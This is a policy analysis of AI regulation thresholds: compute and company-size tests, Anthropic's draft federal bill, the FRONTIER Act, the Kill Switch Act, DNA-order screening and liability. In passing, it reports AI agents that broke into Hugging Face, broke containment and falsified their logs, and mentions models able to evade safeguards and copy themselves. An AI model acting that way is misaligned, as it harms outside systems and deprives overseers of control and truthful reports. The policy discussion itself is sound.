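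After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also compatible with none. The estimate is separate from the 0.79 for the core sequence, although the two intervals have the same upper end.

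A null result from such a small trial does not prove that the models were safe, and by late 2026 developers had released much more capable ones. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and many struggled to get correct answers about DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much models help experts.

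The trial also does not show that a dangerous amount of help exists below a company's threshold. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a complete project, so an improvement on a typical laboratory task is far from an attack. Even a precise estimate of 1.42 would not settle whether a model had reached High or CB-1, because neither company gives a number for "meaningful" or "significant" help. OpenAI also measures help against the tools available in 2021, whereas the trial's control group had the internet of 2025.

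### Dangers without a defined level

OpenAI's framework has five "research categories" for abilities it considers potentially dangerous but that do not yet meet its criteria for High and Critical levels. They include a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, to evade safeguards, and to survive and copy itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and falsified their logs showed some of this behaviour. Under the 2025 framework, a model could become much better at evading safeguards without reaching a new level. If the model was already High in another field, its safeguards would have to withstand any such ability that OpenAI discovered. This requirement would not apply to a model below High.

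OpenAI has since adopted rules that depend less on capability levels. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a developer can restrict a model without first placing it in a new danger category.

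The framework sets no levels for political persuasion. OpenAI handles it through its usage rules and investigations because the expected harm does not meet the framework's definition of severe. To get its own levels, a danger must also cause harm that people feel immediately or cannot feasibly remedy. Even very large harms can fail this test if they are slow. Fine-particle pollution probably would, although it appears to shorten the lives of tens of thousands of older Americans every year.

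Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has no row for hacking, though the company has other policies on misuse. An increase in hacking ability that would move an OpenAI model from High to Critical would therefore not, by itself, move an Anthropic model across any threshold in its policy.

### Harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill

A harm threshold is based on the outcome lawmakers care about, so it needs no proxy. After an accident, officials can count the casualties and estimate the damage, although such a count can leave out many serious events, as it does under SB 53's incident rule. Before an accident, they have to predict the harm, which is much harder.

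Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it circulated in Congress in autumn 2026, relies on such predictions. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. An independent evaluator who found such a danger would have to inform the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

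PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives the example of a model that poses a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage. Even if everyone agreed that the loss was imminent and almost certain, the government could not use the bill to block the model unless it also endangered more than 50 people.

Suppose another model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage. Its expected harm is $100 million, a ninth of the first model's, but only the second model is above the damage threshold. The government might be able to block it if a judge accepted that a 5% chance was "foreseeable" and "imminent". The difference between $900 million and $2 billion hardly justifies treating the second model as the greater concern, though a very large loss can deserve more worry than its expected value suggests, for instance if society could not recover from it.

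If the draft also copies California's rule that the harm must come from a single incident, three separate attacks costing $900 million each would not reach the threshold, despite causing $2.7 billion in damage. Fraud of any size would not count, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out, because it is not one of the three listed dangers.

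The explosion at West, Texas, shows how high these thresholds are. An AI disaster on that scale would fall far below the damage threshold, and with 15 deaths it would pass the casualty threshold only if at least 36 of the injuries were serious.

Nobody can forecast the cost of a cyberattack precisely enough to distinguish $900 million from $1.1 billion. If an evaluator's estimate ran from $300 million to $3 billion, the developer could argue in court that the risk was below the $1 billion threshold. So the government might win only when the likely damage was well above that amount.

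### The dispute over the figures

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the bar for intervention "absurdly high", in comments collected by Zvi Mowshowitz. He said the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its findings and would have to consider the harm to the developer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the bill would make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a model that threatened everyone.

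Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was less hostile. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He also gave a reason for limiting emergency powers: a president could use them against a company he disliked. That is a good reason to require a judge's approval, but it does not justify preventing the judge from acting when the expected damage is $900 million.

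Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the figures came directly from California law. They do come from SB 53, but that law uses them to define which risks developers must plan for and which incidents they must report, while the draft uses them to define when the government may stop a model. A higher threshold is easier to justify for a shutdown than for a report, because a mistaken shutdown does far more harm to a developer and its customers. Still, the use of a figure in a reporting law does not show that it is right for emergency powers.

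In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino also said that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability". The victims of a $900 million attack could still sue under state law, but a lawsuit would compensate them rather than prevent the attack. Calvin argues that the bill would remove some of state courts' power to order a company to stop.

Cimino added that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government has already used export controls to halt access to two Anthropic models, from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. The article also reports that the draft would bar every other department and agency from suspending a model. Congress would need to clarify how the two provisions fit together.

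Mowshowitz objected that an event like the attack on Hugging Face "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The objection appears to be right about blocking a model but wrong about reporting. According to Cimino, the draft requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would cover the Hugging Face attack regardless of the damage. Cimino also conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

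## Proposals to cover what falls below the line, and their costs

Anthropic's draft bill grew out of its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which recommends federal safety duties for large developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU already uses this threshold, which is lower than California's. Other proposals would regulate companies instead of models, let officials name individual models, or control what an attacker needs besides a model. Each proposal would cost somebody money and would close some of the four routes below a threshold (accumulation, proxy failure, avoidance and combination).

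### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

The best argument for the lower threshold is McCandlish's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 also fall between the two thresholds. Lowering the threshold would therefore cover efficient models from the largest companies. It would still miss genome models such as Evo 2 and the eight open-weight models for which Epoch has estimates.

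The benefit would also last only about two years if the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, and less if it fell faster. Anthropic concedes in the framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his 17 October post, which said the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on 30 November that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He also said that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

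If McCandlish is right, some leading models are far below 10^27 operations. But Sacks is right that a start-up could reach 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computing costs about $7 million, and if the price performance of chips keeps doubling every two years, it will cost less than $1 million after six years.

The framework's other tests largely address his objection. To be covered, a developer would also need to have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that earned $20 million and spent $60 million would be exempt even if it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so more companies would pass it over time, though they would still be able to afford to write a safety report.

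Sacks was attacking the draft bill, though, and Baker Botts attributes the size tests to the June framework without saying whether the bill keeps them. It probably does, because the New York politician Alex Bores said the bill "closely matches" the framework, in comments that Mowshowitz collected. If the bill dropped the tests, the objection would be strong.

The size tests protect start-ups by leaving their models unregulated. A small company could publish the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under the framework, whatever the model could do.

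The median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that the lower threshold would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. The number of companies covered would grow less, because one company can release several models and the size tests would exclude many of the other companies. If developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less compute, fewer models than forecast will cross the higher threshold, and the choice between the two thresholds will matter more.

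Lowering the compute threshold also doesn't change the definition of an incident. The framework keeps California's condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury to count as an incident. Anthropic's later draft bill drops that condition for models that break into outside systems.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation covers a company because of its size, and the company's duties extend to all the models it develops. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. A large AI company could not escape regulation by training more efficiently, distilling a small model from a large one, or building a system from several models that each stay below a compute threshold.

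Anthropic's framework partly adopts this idea. Every six months, a covered developer must report on the risks of all the models it offers to outsiders, apparently regardless of the compute used to train them, and of any substantially riskier model it uses internally. But a developer is covered only if it has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

Two bills in Congress also use size tests. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, starts from a compute threshold of 10^26 and sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Its two tests concern the cost of training the system and the money it earns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

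| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, in three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, in three years |
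| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing at American cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A research company that spends $2 billion a year on a very advanced model but has not started selling it would fail the revenue test, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Anthropic's framework would cover the same company because of its spending. A company that earned $600 million a year from AI but spent only $200 million a year would also fall outside the Act's category, because its spending over three years would total $600 million. Cheap methods such as distillation make this second kind of business more likely.

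The bill's revenue test is easy to meet. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the June 2026 discussion draft from which the bill developed required $500 million in revenue a year. The bill requires $50 million over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year, so which developers count as large will usually depend on the spending test.

A company could try to stay below a size test by splitting into separate companies. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer together with its affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company connected to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. Courts might reject that reading, and Congress could easily correct the wording.

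The Kill Switch Act would not cover the event that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, but OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began inside a test. A newly released system might also be exempt at first because it had no revenue in the previous year, unless regulators treated it as a new version of an older one.

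Any size test mainly misses small and non-commercial developers, including the Arc Institute and the universities behind most biology models. It also misses somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model for crime, because they have no revenue to report. Company size predicts reasonably well who can afford compliance and who is likely to develop a new ability first, but it is much worse at predicting who might release or misuse a model once the ability has spread.

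### Letting officials name a model

The EU lets the European Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP on grounds other than compute. This burdens only developers whose models look dangerous, and it directly addresses cases where compute is a poor proxy for risk. Developers also gain less by training just below the threshold if the Commission can still designate their models.

But the power does not cover specialised models such as Evo 2, and developers of general models below the threshold have no duty to run the tests that would bring a dangerous one to the Commission's attention.

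American bank law offers a precedent. The Federal Reserve has discretion over which rules mid-sized banks need, and it used that discretion to place Silicon Valley Bank in the category with the lightest duties. It made that decision with far more information than the AI Office has about small developers.

An official with wide discretion could also favour or punish particular companies. Anthropic's framework recommends procedural and judicial limits on an agency's authority, and the same treatment for all covered models of equal ability. Those limits would slow designation, which is a drawback because a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

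The FRONTIER Act's definitions give no one the power to designate a model below the threshold. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is looser but weaker. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), it asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before a broader release. A flexible definition of those models could cover a dangerous one trained with little compute, but its developer could refuse because the request is voluntary.

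### Thresholds that move

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds must change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recommends pairing any compute threshold with a way to update it. It is harder to agree on whether to raise or lower it. As developers train larger models, a threshold must rise to follow the frontier, but as training becomes more efficient, it must fall to stay at the same level of danger.

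The FRONTIER Act would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years, and would let the official raise them by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the official concluded that 3 × 10^25 operations was now enough to train a dangerous model, lowering the threshold to that level would require a new law from Congress.

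Anthropic's framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it allows changes that make them either stricter or looser. California's officials can only recommend changes.

Authorities have lowered thresholds before, as they did with lead in children's blood. But they relied on measurements of harm at lower doses, and nobody has such measurements for training compute.

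A falling compute threshold would eventually cover a great many people. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which would cover all eight open-weight models in Epoch's estimates. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, that much computing would cost about $2.6 million, or a little under $1 million after allowing for three years of cheaper chips, which universities and small start-ups could afford.

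A size test would spare small developers but defeat the purpose of lowering the threshold. The reason to lower it is that developers who previously could not afford to build a dangerous model now can, and a size test would exempt most of them. A legislature that wants to hold the level of danger constant has to burden small developers more each year. Otherwise, it has to accept that some of them will build such models unregulated.

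### The FRONTIER Act at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act improves on California's law by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. On the published facts, the attack on Hugging Face would qualify if OpenAI's agents ran on a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the bill, offering a new fine-tuning service, releasing a model's weights or adding a feature could also count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This addresses some risks from fine-tuning and combination before release, but only if the original model is above the threshold. The Under Secretary would also still have to write criteria for what counts as substantial.

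The bill does less to address specialised models and composed systems. Like California's law, it covers only general models trained on broad data. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This exclusion is fair to the developer of a harmless component, but when several components each contribute a little, every developer could claim it.

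Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach the House floor in December. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the sponsors were rewriting the bill. The Kill Switch Act was also still in committee in late November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president has to sign them.

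As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The federal threshold could only rise, and no state could have imposed such duties on developers of models below it. According to a summary that co-sponsor Lori Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would preserve state laws that are more protective, so California could still choose to regulate from 10^25 FLOP. Trahan had not published the revised text by the end of November.

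Enforcement is another weakness. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill gives the new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill does little more than define the post, whereas the June draft authorised $100 million a year for an existing federal AI centre and gave it special powers to hire technical experts. West Fertilizer broke rules that applied to it, and inspectors did not notice for years. An agency without staff would probably miss violations by AI developers too.

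### Light reporting below the threshold

A legislature could also require developers below the threshold to file a short registration instead of a full safety framework. They could report how much compute they used, whether they had published the weights and whether anyone had tested for dangerous abilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a framework costs a company $1 million and a registration costs $2,000. For 1,000 small developers, the frameworks would cost $1 billion in total and the registrations $2 million.

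Registration would show officials how much activity lies below the threshold and give them candidates to designate, though it would not by itself make a model safer. It could also reveal accumulation, which reports from large developers will not show.

The EU already has a light tier of rules for ordinary general-purpose models, which requires developers to document them. Many open-weight developers are exempt, so the rules yield the least information about models that nobody can withdraw after release.

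Under American chemical security rules, more than a thousand sites declared their ammonium nitrate, but West Fertilizer did not. An AI registry would likewise miss developers who did not know of the duty to report or chose to ignore it. Cloud companies could help because they know which customers rent large amounts of computing, but they would not see a developer who fine-tuned a model on its own machines.

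Anthropic's framework proposes narrower reporting, in which large developers tell the government and one another when somebody tries to distil their models. These reports could alert officials to a capable small model whose own training compute is below the threshold. They would also help large developers protect their products from cheaper rivals, so an agency would need to check whether each report describes a danger or only competition.

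### Controls outside the model

Somebody who designs a virus with Evo 2 or a chatbot still needs DNA to build it. Anthropic recommends a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for known or predicted hazards and to verify customers who order worrying sequences. The law would also apply to manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a model was trained with 10^22 or 10^27 FLOP, and no matter who fine-tuned it, so it is the most direct answer to the risk from specialised biology models. It burdens DNA suppliers and delays researchers' legitimate orders. Screening can fail if a model designs a harmful sequence that resembles nothing in the supplier's database. A buyer might also order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them. A related control, the National Institutes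 of Health's policy against certain high-risk experiments, is already in place, but it stops only researchers who follow the rules.

The proposed controls on hacking are mostly better defences, because hacking has no equivalent of a DNA order to screen. Anthropic expects AI-assisted hacking to "spread well beyond the handful of developers covered" by its proposed duties. It wants the government to fund an agency that can handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as now, in under seven days, and to set binding schedules for essential services to install patches. Faster patching would have helped against the attacks that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built from Firefox patches that had not yet reached users. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost, as would utilities with old equipment that they cannot easily take out of service.

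Sacks prefers liability. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him telling OpenAI and Anthropic that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) notes that Europe has already chosen this approach, with strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person generally has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

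Liability can apply without a compute threshold, so it would also cover the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect from Anthropic's bill. A start-up whose model contributed to $200 million in damage would probably go bankrupt, as West Fertilizer did, and pay its victims little. Compulsory insurance would leave more money for victims, but it would be another fixed cost for small companies, and insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base their prices.

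Lawsuits are also poorly suited to small harms that add up. A person who loses $500 to a fraudulent email written by AI seldom knows which model wrote it and has little reason to sue. When a system combines models from several developers, a court has to divide the blame among them and the person who combined the models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Liability would then depend partly on the same proxy that the thresholds use, and the maker of a small genome model could argue that the danger was hard to foresee because the model took so little compute to train.

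| Remedy | Accumulation | Proxy failure | Avoidance | Combination | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Little effect | Adds efficient models from large companies; misses Evo 2 and many open-weight models | Slows it until training becomes more efficient | No | EU AI Act |
| Size tests for companies | Partly, for large companies' own models | Misses small and non-commercial developers | Yes, if the law counts affiliates properly | Partly, when one large company builds the system | Bank supervision |
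| Naming individual models | Little effect | Yes, if officials notice the model | Yes, on the same condition | Only partly, since each designation concerns one model | Federal Reserve's discretion over mid-sized banks |
| Falling compute threshold | Partly, at growing cost to small developers | Only where efficiency is the cause | Partly | No | Blood lead levels |
| Light reporting | Reveals it | Helps officials find missed models | Weak against developers who do not file | Only if the form asks about systems | Ammonium nitrate reports; EU documentation |
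| DNA-order screening | Little effect | Yes, for biology | Yes, for biology | Partly; buyers can split orders | Related limits on risky experiments |
| Liability | Weak | Yes, after the harm | Yes, if the developer can pay | Hard to divide the blame | EU product liability rules |
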